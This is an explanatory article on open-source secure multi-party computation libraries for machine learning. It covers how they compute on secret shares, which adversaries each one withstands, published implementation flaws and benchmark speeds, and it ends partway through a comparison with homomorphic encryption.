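# Open-source software for secure multi-party computation in machine learning

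## How does this software run a neural network on hidden data?

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its input hidden from the others. The field goes back to Yao's Millionaires' problem from the 1980s, in which two millionaires want to find out who is richer without telling each other how much they own.

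MPC has two main uses in machine learning, private prediction and joint training. In the first, a company might have a model that predicts a disease from a patient's record. A clinic wants the prediction but isn't allowed to share the record, and the company doesn't want to give away its model. With MPC they can run the model together, and only the clinic learns the prediction. OpenMined's *What is Secure Multi-Party Computation?* describes a similar case, with a cloud provider in place of the company. For joint training, *CrypTen* (Knott, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of medical research institutions that want to train a better diagnostic model together without sharing their patients' data. Each institution inputs its records, and at the end the participants reveal only the trained model.

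Five open-source projects did the most to bring these methods to machine learning. CrypTen, from Meta's AI researchers, copies the interface of the machine-learning library PyTorch so that people with no background in cryptography can use MPC. Dahl, Mancuso and colleagues presented TF Encrypted on behalf of the company Dropout Labs in *Private Machine Learning in TensorFlow using Secure Computation* (2018). It is a layer on top of Google's TensorFlow library for experiments with private machine learning. MP-SPDZ, from Data61, part of the Australian science agency CSIRO, runs the same program under many different protocols so that researchers can compare their performance. Programs are written in a Python-based language, and Keller counted 30 protocol variants in *MP-SPDZ* (2020). SecretFlow-SPU, from the Chinese financial-technology company Ant Group, is a compiler and runtime that runs existing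 JAX, TensorFlow or PyTorch programs under MPC with a few changed lines (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, *SecretFlow-SPU*, 2023). Earlier versions of PySyft, from the non-profit OpenMined, could split PyTorch data into secret shares, but researchers now use it to send their code to the data owner's server and get back only the results, according to OpenMined's *PySyft* page.

### Fractions, rings and shares

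A neural network computes with fractions, but the cryptography in these libraries works in a ring, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to Q−1 with arithmetic that wraps around to 0 at Q. Setting Q = 2^64 is convenient because 64-bit processors already wrap around at that point. The software converts each fraction to a fixed-point number in the ring by multiplying it by a set scale and rounding to a whole number.

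As a small example, let Q be 65,536 and the scale 16. The clinic holds one input value, 1.5, which becomes x = 24. The company holds one model weight, 2.25, which becomes y = 36. Negative numbers take the upper half of the ring, so −1.5 would be 65,512. Rounding removes any detail finer than a sixteenth, so real libraries use a much larger scale, such as 2^16.

The clinic splits x into two secret shares, random-looking numbers that add up to x in the ring. It draws a random number from the ring, say 15,560, and sends that to the company. It keeps 24 − 15,560, which wraps around to 50,000. The company learns nothing about x, because each possible value of x would pair 15,560 with a different clinic share, and the clinic was equally likely to draw 15,560 in every case. The company splits its weight the same way, sending 12,345 to the clinic and keeping 53,227.

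To add two hidden values, each party adds the two shares it holds, and the results are shares of the sum. The clinic gets 62,345 and the company gets 3,251 (after wrapping), which together make 60, or 3.75. To multiply a hidden value by a number that everybody knows, each party multiplies its own share by that number. Neither operation requires the parties to send messages.

### Multiplying two hidden numbers

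A product of two hidden numbers takes more work. Written out in shares, it contains cross terms, the clinic's share of x times the company's share of y and the reverse, and neither party holds both factors of those. The usual remedy is a trick that the cryptographer Donald Beaver published in the early 1990s. The parties start with a Beaver triple, that is, shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c = ab. Nobody among them knows a, b or c. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. Then the two exchange the results, which opens two numbers to both of them:

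ε = x − a and δ = y − b.

Since x = a + ε and y = b + δ, the product is

xy = (a + ε)(b + δ) = c + εb + δa + εδ.

On the right-hand side every hidden number stands alone or next to a public one, so the parties can compute their shares of the whole expression locally. With a = 10, b = 30 and c = 300, the toy example runs like this:

| Value | Clinic's share | Company's share | Sum in the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
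| x | 50,000 | 15,560 | 24 |
| y | 12,345 | 53,227 | 36 |
| a | 4,000 | 61,546 | 10 |
| b | 100 | 65,466 | 30 |
| c | 20,000 | 45,836 | 300 |
| ε (opened) | 46,000 | 19,550 | 14 |
| δ (opened) | 12,245 | 53,297 | 6 |
| xy | 45,484 | 20,916 | 864 |

The clinic's last entry is 20,000 + 14 × 100 + 6 × 4,000 + 14 × 6 = 45,484. The company computes 45,836 + 14 × 65,466 + 6 × 61,546 = 1,331,636, which wraps around to 20,916. Only the clinic adds the public term εδ, which is 14 × 6 here, because the term would be counted twice if both added it.

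Opening ε reveals nothing about x because a is uniformly random, so 14 is as likely for x = 24 as for any other x. This holds only if a is used once. If the parties masked a second value x′ with the same a, the difference between the two opened numbers would reveal x − x′. Every multiplication therefore needs a fresh triple. Triples do not depend on the data, so they can be prepared in advance. CrypTen, TF Encrypted and the old PySyft use a dealer for this, a separate party that the others have to trust. Opening takes one communication round, an exchange of messages that the parties must finish before the computation can continue.

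### Getting the scale back

Both factors were scaled by 16, so their product, 864, is scaled by 256. It represents the right answer, 864 ÷ 256 = 3.375, but the next layer of the network needs a number scaled by 16. The parties therefore have to divide the hidden product by 16, a step known as truncation.

Having each party divide its own share takes the least work. Each party must treat its share as a signed number, with the upper half of the ring representing negatives, so the clinic's 45,484 becomes −20,052 while the company's 20,916 stays the same. Dividing by 16 and dropping the remainder gives −1,253 and 1,307. They sum to 54, which represents 54 ÷ 16 = 3.375. Dropped remainders can put the result off by one unit in the last place, but here they cancel.

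Dividing each share separately occasionally gives a badly wrong result. If the shares of 864 were 33,000 and 33,400, both would count as negative, −32,536 and −32,136, and the division would give −2,033 and −2,008. Their sum decodes to about −252.6. The error arises because the two signed shares add up to 864 only after a wrap around the ring, and dividing them separately doesn't account for the wrap. Knott, Venkataraman and colleagues, in *Supplemental Material for CrypTen*, put the chance of this error at x/Q for two parties, where x is the number to be divided and Q is the size of the ring. In the toy ring that is 864 in 65,536, or about 1.3 percent, which is too high for practical use. With Q = 2^64 and a scale of 2^16, the same product would fail about once in 1.3 billion times.

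The risk grows quickly with more than two parties, so CrypTen uses a more careful method. The parties add a shared random number whose wrap count is already available, and reveal the masked sum. From this they compute a hidden count of how often the shares of x wrap, and use it to correct the division. CrypTen skips one slow comparison in this procedure, which leaves a failure chance of x/Q regardless of the number of parties. TF Encrypted offers a choice between the method that needs no communication but occasionally fails and a conservative one that needs a communication round. MP-SPDZ also has an exact version, and a faster one that rounds at random. When rounding to whole numbers, the faster version turns 0.25 into 0 three times out of four and into 1 otherwise.

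### From one product to a layer

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which consists only of multiplications and additions. The parties could use a separate triple for each multiplication, but Beaver's formula also holds if a, b and c are matrices with c = ab. They can therefore mask the whole input matrix and the whole weight matrix once and open both in a single round. For example, one network in the TF Encrypted benchmarks has a first layer that turns the 784 pixels of an image into 128 numbers. For a batch of 100 images, that layer takes about 10 million multiplications, so separate triples would require opening about 20 million masked values. A matrix triple requires opening only 178,752, one for each pixel in the batch and one for each weight. Convolutions, the sliding filters of image-recognition networks, work the same way. The parties can also add up all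 the products that go into an output before they truncate, so each output needs only one truncation.

The activation function that follows is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. No combination of additions and multiplications does this exactly, so the parties have to act on the sign of a number without finding out what the sign is.

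In the signed reading, the top bit of a number gives its sign, 1 for negative and 0 for positive. But the top bits of the two shares are not enough to determine the sign of the value. After truncation, the clinic holds −1,253, which is 64,283 as a ring element and has top bit 1. The company holds 1,307, which has top bit 0. Those two bits add up to 1, which would make the value negative, but the value is 54. The remaining 15 bits of the two shares add up to 32,822, just enough to carry into the top bit and flip it to 0. The sign therefore depends on carries from all the lower bits, which neither party can work out alone.

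CrypTen does this by changing the kind of share. Each party writes its own share in binary and splits every bit into shared bits, which look random but whose XOR (sum modulo 2) is the original bit. The parties then add the two binary numbers with an adder circuit. XOR steps in the circuit, like any addition, need no triples or communication. AND steps are multiplications modulo 2, so they need both. A well-designed adder combines the carries in a tree instead of passing them along one by one, and by Knott and colleagues' formula, two parties need six rounds for 64-bit numbers. When the GPU runs out of memory, CrypTen switches to an adder that uses less memory but takes more rounds.

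Each party takes the top bit of its binary share of the result, which gives it a share of the sign bit s without communicating. These shares are in XOR form, so the parties cannot yet multiply s by x. To convert s back to arithmetic form, they use a random bit r that the dealer has supplied in both forms. They open z = s XOR r, which reveals nothing about s because r is random, and compute r + z − 2rz. This equals r when z is 0 and 1 − r when z is 1, so it equals s in both cases. Finally, they use a Beaver multiplication to multiply x by 1 − s, which gives the ReLU.

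A ReLU takes about eight rounds, including the conversion back and the final product, while the matrix product before it takes one. The software can process all of a layer's outputs together, so a wider layer increases the amount of data but not the number of rounds. Max-pooling, which picks the largest of several neighbouring values, needs more rounds because CrypTen by default finds a maximum through successive stages of knock-out comparisons. Dahl and colleagues avoided comparisons in their 2018 benchmarks by replacing ReLU with polynomials that approximate it between −3 and 3. Functions such as softmax, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities, need approximations in any case.

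The parties also use comparisons to evaluate if-statements. They cannot skip a branch, because skipping would reveal whether the condition was true. Instead, they compute both outcomes, u and v, and combine them as su + (1 − s)v, where the hidden bit s is the result of the comparison. Programs that are fast because they usually avoid a slow branch lose that advantage.

Training requires few new operations. To adjust the weights, the software works backwards through the network's layers, again using matrix products, and multiplies by the hidden bits from each ReLU. CrypTen derives these steps automatically, as PyTorch does. The programmer sees little of this. In CrypTen's own example, a few lines of code encrypt a trained image classifier and a picture, run the classifier on the picture and reveal the output. With SPU, the programmer marks which data belong to whom and which function has to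 stay private, and SecretFlow's *SPU (Secure Processing Unit)* says this requires no knowledge of MPC.

### Other ways to multiply

MP-SPDZ and SPU also support three-party protocols that don't need Beaver triples. The owner of x splits it into three shares and gives each party two of them. If y is shared the same way, the product xy has nine terms, and for each term at least one party holds both factors. Each party adds up three terms by itself and sends one masked number to another party, so that each again holds two of three shares, this time of xy. However, any two parties could read everything by combining their shares.

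MP-SPDZ also uses garbled circuits and homomorphic encryption, which differ more fundamentally from secret sharing. With garbled circuits, one party encrypts a binary circuit gate by gate and the other evaluates it without seeing the values inside. The number of communication rounds stays fixed however long the computation is, but according to MP-SPDZ's *Getting Started* guide, the extra work of doing integer arithmetic in binary form often cancels the gain. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations directly on encrypted numbers, and MP-SPDZ uses it mainly to let the parties produce Beaver triples without a dealer.

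## Whom does each library protect against?

In the toy example, the clinic and the company both followed the protocol. The protocol determines whether the data stay hidden when a party cheats or when several parties pool what they know. Cryptographers therefore state what corrupted parties may do and how many there may be.

Semi-honest security protects against parties that follow the protocol but try to learn from what they see. It suits hospitals that trust one another to run the agreed software but are not allowed to exchange records. It also protects against a thief who copies everything on one party's machine, but not against a party that alters its software. Suppose the company's share of the final result is 1,307, but it sends 1,323. The clinic then decodes 4.375 instead of 3.375 and has no way to detect the error.

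Malicious security holds even when corrupted parties depart from the protocol. Usually, the honest parties detect the cheating and abort. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK* that a cheater can therefore still block the computation by forcing repeated aborts. Malicious security also does not stop a party from entering false data at the start.

Honest-majority protocols are designed for settings where fewer than half of the parties are corrupted, so a three-party protocol withstands one corrupted party but fails if two collude. Dishonest-majority protocols usually withstand the corruption of all parties but one. Two-party protocols always belong to this second group, because one corrupted party is half of the total. Parties are counted by who controls the machines, so three servers under one administrator count as a single party.

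| Library and protocol | Security | Computing parties | Corrupted parties it withstands | Dealer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrypTen (2021 paper) | Semi-honest | Two or more | All but one | Yes |
| PySyft (older releases) | Semi-honest | Two | One | Yes |
| TF Encrypted, Pond (2018 paper) | Semi-honest | Two | One | Yes |
| TF Encrypted, ABY3 (tests on TensorFlow 2.9.1) | Semi-honest | Three | One | No |
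| SPU, ABY3 | Semi-honest | Three | One | No |
| SPU, Semi2k | Semi-honest | Two or more | All but one | Yes |
| SPU, Cheetah | Semi-honest | Two | One | No |
| MP-SPDZ, Semi2k | Semi-honest | Two or more | All but one | No |
| MP-SPDZ, Rep3 | Semi-honest or malicious | Three | One | No |
| MP-SPDZ, Rep4 | Malicious | Four | One | No |
| MP-SPDZ, MASCOT and SPDZ2k | Malicious | Two or more | All but one | No |

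Ma and colleagues designed SPU to take its threat model from whichever protocol the user selects, and the three protocols that SecretFlow documents are all semi-honest. For TF Encrypted, Dahl and colleagues originally used two servers and a dealer, an arrangement that the library's *Pond* still describes. The tests in its README now use ABY3, a three-party protocol that needs no dealer. The PySyft row follows Knott and colleagues, who class PySyft as a two-party, semi-honest system. That classification does not apply to current PySyft, where the data owner's server works on readable data.

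MP-SPDZ is the only one of the five with malicious security, and the table shows only part of its range. The protocol matrix in the MP-SPDZ guide lists seven security models, from semi-honest parties with a dealer to malicious parties in a dishonest majority. One model in between is covert security, where a cheater has a substantial but not near-certain chance of being caught. For most models, the user can choose between arithmetic modulo a prime, arithmetic modulo a power of two, binary shares and garbled circuits. Protocols with the same name can require different trust assumptions in different libraries. For example, Semi2k needs a dealer in SPU but not in MP-SPDZ, where the parties produce their own shared random numbers.

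### What the dealer could learn

Knott and colleagues prove that CrypTen leaks nothing to semi-honest parties as long as at least one party is uncorrupted. The proof assumes an honest dealer. In the toy example, the dealer generated a = 10, b = 30 and c = 300, but it does not normally see ε and δ, because the clinic and the company send those only to each other. If the company passes ε = 14 to the dealer, the dealer can add a = 10 to get the clinic's input, x = 24. Similarly, adding b = 30 to δ = 6 gives the company's weight, y = 36. A dealer that colludes with a single party can therefore read every input to a multiplication, however many honest parties remain.

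A dishonest dealer can also falsify results on its own. If it hands out shares of 301 instead of 300, the product is 865 rather than 864, and a semi-honest protocol doesn't check for this.

By default, SPU's Semi2k uses a "trusted first party", meaning one of the computing parties generates the random numbers. SecretFlow's developers say this makes the protocol suitable only for debugging. If the company in the example generated the triple, it would know a and also see ε, so it could work out x without colluding with anybody.

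CrypTen users should also check whether a separate dealer supplies their triples. The 2021 paper describes the dealer as part of the design, but test code suggests that users have to turn it on. The code, collected in Snyk's *How to use the crypten.mpc function in crypten*, saves CrypTen's default provider of triples and then switches to one named TrustedThirdParty.

In older PySyft, the programmer names a separate worker, the "crypto provider", which generates each triple and sends out the shares, according to PySyft's *syft.frameworks.torch.mpc.beaver*. Dahl and colleagues note that TF Encrypted's dealer can work entirely offline if it is told in advance what the other parties will compute. Working offline keeps the dealer from seeing the later messages, but a stored copy of the triple's *a* value would be just as useful to a party that wanted to cheat.

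MP-SPDZ's dishonest-majority protocols replace the dealer with either homomorphic encryption or oblivious transfer, in which a receiver obtains one of two messages without the sender learning which. Oblivious transfer takes less computation but more communication than homomorphic encryption. Knott and colleagues chose a dealer for CrypTen because it was more efficient, but planned to add such methods.

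### How authentication codes catch cheating

Protocols such as MASCOT and SPDZ2k detect a changed share by attaching a message authentication code (MAC) to every hidden value. The parties hold shares of a random key α that none of them knows. For each hidden value x, they hold shares of both x and αx.

If x is 24 again and α is 1,001, then αx is 24,024. When the parties open x, the company adds 1 to its share, so everybody sees 25. To check this number, each party multiplies its share of α by 25 and subtracts the result from its share of αx. The outcomes should add up to zero, but here they add up to 24,024 − 25,025 = −1,001. In general, an error e shifts the sum by −αe. To hide the error, the company would have to guess αe and add it to its share of αx. Each party must commit to its outcome before seeing the others', because otherwise the last one could pick a number that brings the sum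 to zero.

The codes remain valid during computation. Adding shares of αx and αy gives shares of α(x + y), and once a triple is available, Beaver's formula uses only additions and multiplications by public numbers. The triples need codes too, and the parties must check that c equals ab through a step called sacrifice, which uses up some triples to test that the others are correct.

Cheating is easier to hide in the ring. If the company adds 32,768, half the size of the toy ring, it flips the sign bit, and αe is 32,768 if α is odd and 0 if α is even. The company therefore has to guess only whether α is odd, and it goes undetected half the time. Arithmetic modulo a prime does not have this problem, because every nonzero error gives a different αe for each α. SPDZ2k solves it for rings by lengthening all values, including α, by s bits. De Viti and colleagues give the remaining chance of undetected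 cheating as 2^−s. With s = 40, a common choice, this is less than one in a trillion, but a 64-bit number takes up 104 bits.

### The price of malicious security

With an honest majority, malicious security roughly doubles the communication per multiplication. In the semi-honest three-party protocol from the previous section, the parties send three numbers in total per multiplication. Brüggemann and Schneider (2026), in *When Trying to Catch Cheaters Breaks the MPC*, count six for SWIFT, a maliciously secure three-party protocol, and six for the four-party protocol Fantastic Four, which MP-SPDZ calls Rep4.

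The increase has been larger with a dishonest majority. Li and Song (2026), in *Malicious Security Comes Free in SPDZ*, report that the best semi-honest version of SPDZ, the protocol family MP-SPDZ is named after, sends 4n numbers per multiplication for n parties. Earlier malicious versions either sent at least 10n or also needed homomorphic encryption. Li and Song's new protocol achieves malicious security with 4n. All three figures are averages over large computations, and the 4n figures also assume a generator that lets the parties expand short random seeds into many shared random numbers with almost no communication. The counts are for arithmetic in a field, such as the numbers modulo a prime. They leave out computing time, so they do not show how much faster a neural network would run.

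De Viti and colleagues measured MP-SPDZ's protocols on a cluster with fast network links, mostly using three parties with one processor core each. They chose input sizes that showed the differences between protocols and stopped any run after ten minutes. For maliciously secure protocols with a dishonest majority, they sorted 128 numbers instead of the 1,024 used in the other security models, and multiplied lists of 1,024 numbers instead of 65,536. Running times can't be compared directly because the input sizes differ, but the sizes roughly indicate how much more demanding this setting is.

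Protecting against malicious parties does not always make a protocol slower. When De Viti and colleagues limited the network speed, a three-party protocol with malicious security compared numbers faster than Yao's garbled circuits, a two-party method with only semi-honest security. Their implementation of Yao's method represents each bit by a 128-bit value, so it sends far more data. But the three-party protocol is secure only if no two parties collude, whereas Yao's method relies on both parties following the protocol.

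Protocols within the same security model also differ in efficiency. For three parties, at most one of them malicious, the MP-SPDZ guide recommends the SY protocol. Of the guide's options for this setting, only SY has a communication cost for dot products, the basic step of matrix multiplication, that stays constant regardless of vector length. In De Viti and colleagues' tests, SY in a ring was also the fastest malicious honest-majority protocol for matrix multiplication.

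### Proofs and code

The protections above apply to protocols on paper. A security proof does not cover programming errors, and it may not cover the version of the protocol that people implement. MP-SPDZ's developers warn that the software may not have had the security review that critical production code should have. Kyster, Nielsen and colleagues (2025), in *Rushing at SPDZ*, judged that no open-source MPC implementation was ready for production.

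MP-SPDZ's *Security Fixes* lists 14 problems that the developers have fixed. One was a missing initialisation that set all shares of the MAC key α to zero in binary computations. With α = 0, the product αe is zero for every error e, so the check would have accepted any change. Another bug made every 64th random bit a zero, and the developers noticed only when it caused trouble in setting up machine-learning models.

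A third problem came from running several threads at once. Kyster and colleagues found that SPDZ's check can leak the MAC key, and that when threads run in parallel, a cheater can exploit the leak to falsify results and sometimes learn inputs. Two of the three implementations they examined were vulnerable. They are credited in MP-SPDZ's list with finding attacks that were possible when one thread used another's results before the check. In the toy example, the failed check opened the number −1,001, which reveals the key, α. MP-SPDZ's developers have therefore added a fix that removes the key after a failure.

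Brüggemann and Schneider's attack on Fantastic Four, presented at Eurocrypt 2026, exploited the protocol's defence against cheating. Fantastic Four splits a hidden value into four numbered shares, and each party holds all of them except the one with its own number. For most messages in a multiplication, two parties can compute the same content. One sends the message, and the other sends a hash, a short fingerprint of the message, so that the receiver can check that they match. To save communication, the protocol collects the hashes and compares them only after many multiplications.

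Suppose the parties compute c = ab and then e = cd, and party 3 is corrupted:

1. During the first multiplication, party 3 adds 1 to a message for party 2. Party 2 now holds c1 + 1 where it should hold c1.
2. In the second multiplication, party 2 sends party 3 a masked message that contains the product of c1 and d3. Because of the extra 1, the message is too large by exactly d3, the one share of d that party 3 lacks.
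3. Party 4 still has the correct c1, so its hash belongs to the correct message.
4. Party 3 subtracts a guess for d3 from the message it received, computes the hash and compares. If the two match, it knows d3 and therefore d.

The check detects the cheating and the parties abort, but by then party 3 has the information it wanted. If d is a yes-or-no diagnosis, two guesses are enough. For 32-bit numbers, party 3 can try every possibility, and Brüggemann and Schneider consider even 64 bits too few for proper protection. They also tested the attack on MP-SPDZ version 0.4.2. In the demonstration code for *When Trying to Catch Cheaters Breaks the MPC*, a party that has no input and should receive no output learns whether another party's input is 42.

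The error went unnoticed because the original security proofs implicitly assumed an immediate check after each multiplication. The papers described delaying the check as an optimisation, and programmers implemented it. Brüggemann and Schneider proposed running all the comparisons inside a small MPC computation that reveals only whether everything matched. This adds almost no overhead to a large computation. MP-SPDZ's maintainers chose the simpler fix of checking after every round, which prevents the attack but requires more checks as the number of successive multiplications grows. They made the fix before the attack became public in March 2026, and Brüggemann and Schneider added the repaired MP-SPDZ release to their paper in July. Rep4 in version 0.4.2 remains vulnerable.

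MP-SPDZ's list exists because outsiders examined the code and the developers published what they found, so it does not show that MP-SPDZ is the least safe of the five. Many of the entries also concern defences against malicious parties, which the documented protocols of the other four lack. In CrypTen, for example, a malicious party can change a result without exploiting a bug. A library without a similar list is not necessarily safe, since fewer people may have examined it. On its *SPU* page, SecretFlow thanks an outside group for security advisories but does not describe them. It also warns users not to run the bundled demonstration module in production.

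These problems are common enough in MPC that specialists have begun to collect them. In 2026 the security firm zkSecurity helped launch mpcsec.org, a public reference on implementation mistakes, with contributors from three other companies. According to zkSecurity's *New on mpcsec.org* (2026), the site now has a searchable bug tracker with cases from deployments, disclosures and audits, each linked to the type of mistake behind it. MP-SPDZ's list refers to the site for the multi-threading flaw.

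### What the parties learn anyway

These libraries hide the numbers in a model, but even without bugs or cheating they reveal its architecture, because all the parties must carry out the same steps. In SPU every computing node receives the same compiled program, and in CrypTen every party executes the same code. The parties can therefore see the number and type of layers, as well as the tensor shapes, which give the size of the inputs and of each layer. In older versions of PySyft even the dealer learns shapes, since each request for a triple includes the sizes of a and b.

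The output can also leak information. In the toy example, the clinic can divide the output, 3.375, by its own input, 1.5, to get the company's secret weight, 2.25. A real network's weights can't be recovered with a single division, but someone who can submit many inputs and see exact outputs can learn a good deal about the model. A jointly trained model may also reveal something about its training records. MPC does not prevent either leak, because the parties agreed to reveal the output or the trained model.

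The parties can reduce the leakage by restricting who receives the output, how precise it is and how many queries a client may make. Knott and colleagues point to differential privacy for a mathematical limit on the leakage. It adds random noise so that the result depends only slightly on any one person's record. CrypTen can generate suitable noise under MPC, but in their 2021 paper they left training with differential privacy to future work.

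## What can each library compute, how fast and how accurately?

CrypTen carries out a program one call at a time. When the Python code multiplies two hidden matrices, the parties immediately run the multiplication protocol. Knott and colleagues chose this approach because such programs are easier to debug and can use any Python construct. They accepted that the programs might have run faster with a compiler, which works on the whole program before it runs.

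TF Encrypted runs programs through TensorFlow, which arranges the operations in a graph and schedules them. However, TensorFlow has no optimisations for MPC, where a multiplication may require sending a message and an addition takes almost no time.

SPU's compiler rewrites programs so that they run faster on secret data. XLA, Google's compiler for machine learning, first turns JAX code into a graph. SPU then translates the graph into its own instructions and labels every tensor as secret or public. If a program multiplies a secret number by two public ones in turn, SPU multiplies the public ones first, which saves a truncation on secret data. It also avoids duplicate work in max-pooling during training. Ordinary frameworks search for the largest value in each window in both the forward and backward passes, while SPU keeps its position from the first search. When Ma and colleagues switched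 off all such rewrites for one convolutional network, a training batch took 4.63 seconds instead of 2.37. Nearly all of the difference came from max-pooling and a faster way of dividing by a square root.

MP-SPDZ compiles Python-like code to bytecode, a list of simple instructions for a virtual machine that supports all of its protocols.

| Library | Layers and models | Training methods | Using an existing model | Processor |
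|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrypTen | Dense, convolution, pooling, batch normalisation, softmax | SGD | Imports PyTorch models through the ONNX file format | CPU or GPU |
| TF Encrypted | Dense, convolution, max-pooling | SGD, Adam, AMSGrad | Programmer replaces TensorFlow calls | CPU in the tests below |
| SPU | Most models that XLA can compile, including Transformers | SGD, Adam, AMSGrad | Runs JAX, TensorFlow or PyTorch code with small changes | CPU in the tests below |
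| MP-SPDZ | Dense, convolution, max-pooling, dropout, regression, decision trees | SGD, Adam | Imports PyTorch models whose layers form a simple sequence | CPU in the tests below |
| PySyft (older releases) | Dense layers with ReLU in OpenMined's demonstration | SGD | Converts PyTorch models | CPU or GPU |

SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the basic method of adjusting a network's weights, and Adam and AMSGrad are refinements of it. The MP-SPDZ row is based on MP-SPDZ's *Machine Learning* guide. According to a comment in MP-SPDZ's *Source code for Compiler.ml*, the machine-learning module is a work in progress, and its developers have tested training only for consecutive layers. SPU cannot use a hidden value to decide when a loop stops.

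OpenMined's *Encrypted Training with PyTorch + PySyft* shows PySyft training a small network on 640 handwritten digits, although Knott and colleagues list the library as unable to train models. After 20 passes, the network classified 95 percent of 640 test digits correctly. A batch of 64 images took 3.2 seconds, compared with 13 milliseconds in ordinary PyTorch. The demonstration measured the network's errors by squared differences because the usual measure requires softmax and a logarithm, which OpenMined considered impractical at PySyft's precision.

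### Approximating exponentials and division

The protocols offer addition, multiplication, comparison and truncation. The libraries approximate softmax and GELU because these operations can't compute either one exactly. Softmax divides the exponential of each output by the sum of all the exponentials. GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that many Transformers use, contains a function with no exact formula in these operations.

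For the exponential, CrypTen uses

e^x ≈ (1 + x/2^t)^(2^t).

To approximate eˣ, the parties divide x by 2ᵗ, add 1 and square the result t times. *CrypTorch* (Liu, Tan and Maeng, 2025) reports that both CrypTen and SPU use t = 8 by default. For x = −2, this gives 0.1343, about 0.8 percent below the exact value of 0.1353. Each squaring has to wait for the one before it, which makes the exponential slow even for a single number.

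The formula fails for very negative inputs. At x = −512, the parties start with −1, and squaring gives 1, although e^−512 is practically zero. At x = −600, the result would be about 7 × 10^32, which does not fit in the ring. Such inputs can occur because softmax implementations usually subtract the largest value from the others first. Liu and colleagues encountered inputs below −512 when they used the language model BERT to classify text, and the default settings of CrypTen and SPU ruined the model's output. Some SPU examples contain a patch that sets the exponential to zero in this range, but the extra comparison reduces speed by 48 percent.

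To find 1/x, CrypTen starts from a guess y and repeatedly replaces it with y(2 − xy). For x = 4, its standard guess is 0.0936, and four steps give 0.152, 0.212, 0.244 and 0.2499. CrypTen has to compute an exponential to get the initial guess.

CrypTen approximates GELU by adding up the first terms of a series that converges poorly for inputs above 1. Knott and colleagues blame this for larger errors in their vision transformer than in their other models. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) replaces GELU with 0 for inputs below −4 and with the input x itself above 3, where GELU is close to those values, and fits two polynomials in between. At x = 1 this gives 0.833 instead of 0.841, and the error never exceeds about 0.014.

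The precision a network needs varies from layer to layer. When Liu and colleagues replaced the exponential in a vision transformer's second softmax with the crudest approximation that still cut off very negative inputs, accuracy fell by 0.68 percent. The same change in the fourth softmax lowered accuracy by 4.2 percent. Their compiler, CrypTorch, tests approximations layer by layer on unprotected sample data and keeps the fastest ones that stay within an accuracy limit the user sets.

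### Speed on neural networks

In 2021, Knott and colleagues ran two CrypTen parties on a single machine, each with its own Nvidia P100 GPU. With both the image and the model hidden, a prediction took 2.49 seconds for ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and 8.47 seconds for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Predictions would probably take longer between separate organisations, because data can move between GPUs in one machine about 20 times faster than between two machines on a fast data-centre network. On a text classifier and a speech recogniser, CrypTen was roughly 300 to 1,000 times slower than PyTorch. Most of the extra computation in the text classifier came from looking up words. A normal lookup would reveal which word the text contains, so CrypTen multiplies by the entire table of 519,820 words.

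Some of CrypTen's slowness comes from its code rather than from MPC. The GPU libraries it uses cannot multiply 64-bit integers, so CrypTen splits each integer into pieces and multiplies them as floating-point numbers. Liu and colleagues replaced these routines with integer ones, which made matrix products 96.2 times faster and convolutions 14.4 times faster on an Nvidia A5000. ReLU became only 5.4 times faster, even with a shortcut that assumes the input lies within a certain range.

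These changes shifted the bottleneck in BERT, ViT-B/16 and the image classifier EfficientNet to the multiplications and comparisons inside approximations, which now took 72.8 to 97 percent of the time. In ResNet-18, ReLU and max-pooling still took most of the time. With both better routines and tuned approximations, CrypTorch ran 3.22 to 8.6 times faster than CrypTen on a simulated local network. Tuning alone made it 1.20 to 1.38 times faster when accuracy could drop by no more than half a percent.

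These runs hid the input but not the model, which makes them easier than the 2021 tests. Liu and colleagues also left ViT-B/16 out of the comparison with CrypTen because CrypTen could not run it. Knott and colleagues had run it in CrypTen, but they took the model from a different software library, which may explain the different results.

Ma and colleagues compared four of the five projects directly in 2023. They used three cloud machines with four virtual CPU cores each and trained four small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The local network carried 10.1 gigabits per second with a round-trip delay of 0.1 milliseconds, and the wide-area network carried 300 megabits with a delay of 40 milliseconds. The results for one of the larger networks, trained with SGD, were:

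| Library | Accuracy | Seconds per batch, local network | Seconds per batch, wide-area network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPU | 98.8% | 1.81 | 12.98 |
| MP-SPDZ | 98.5% | 2.10 | 50.05 |
| TF Encrypted | 98.9% | 7.23 | 22.41 |
| CrypTen | 97.3% | 34.06 | 272.11 |

Ma and colleagues, whose employer Ant Group develops SPU, count it as the fastest in 23 of 24 settings across all networks and training methods, though one of these is a tie with TF Encrypted to two decimal places. CrypTen was also at a disadvantage because it ran without GPUs, which make it 10 to 100 times faster by Knott and colleagues' measurements, and used a protocol for any number of parties, while the other three libraries used one designed for exactly three.

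The slowdown compared with unprotected computation varies widely. In SPU, training a logistic regression took 16.7 times as long as on an ordinary CPU, and training a network that compresses and regenerates images took 42.7 times as long. Training an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step, took 2,384.7 times as long, or two hours instead of three seconds. The LSTM's many small steps probably account for much of this, since each has to wait for messages from the one before.

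In *Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning*, Keller and Sun (2022) report a complete training run on MNIST for a network with two convolutional and two dense layers. It reached 99 percent accuracy in under an hour and 99.2 percent in 3.5 hours, within 0.2 percent of the same network trained without protection. Ma and colleagues used Keller's scripts for the MP-SPDZ tests above.

Language models are much larger. In 2023, Dong and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B, Meta's model with seven billion parameters, on SPU without retraining it. They knew of no earlier MPC run with a model of that size. With three semi-honest parties, generating one token (a word or part of a word) took around five minutes, so an answer of 100 tokens would take more than eight hours.

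### Where homomorphic encryption was faster

A company that wants to protect its customers' inputs could also use fully homomorphic encryption, which needs only one server. *A Pragmatic Comparison of Cryptographic Computation Technologies for Machine Learning* (Taubert, Skuta and Lorünser, 2026) compares SPU with Concrete-ML, Zama's library for this kind of encryption, on ordinary CPUs.

| Task | SPU, seconds | Concrete-ML, seconds |
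|---|---|---|
| Product of 10 × 10 matrices | 0.059 | 0.028 |
| Product of 100 × 100 matrices | 0.078 | 2.789 |
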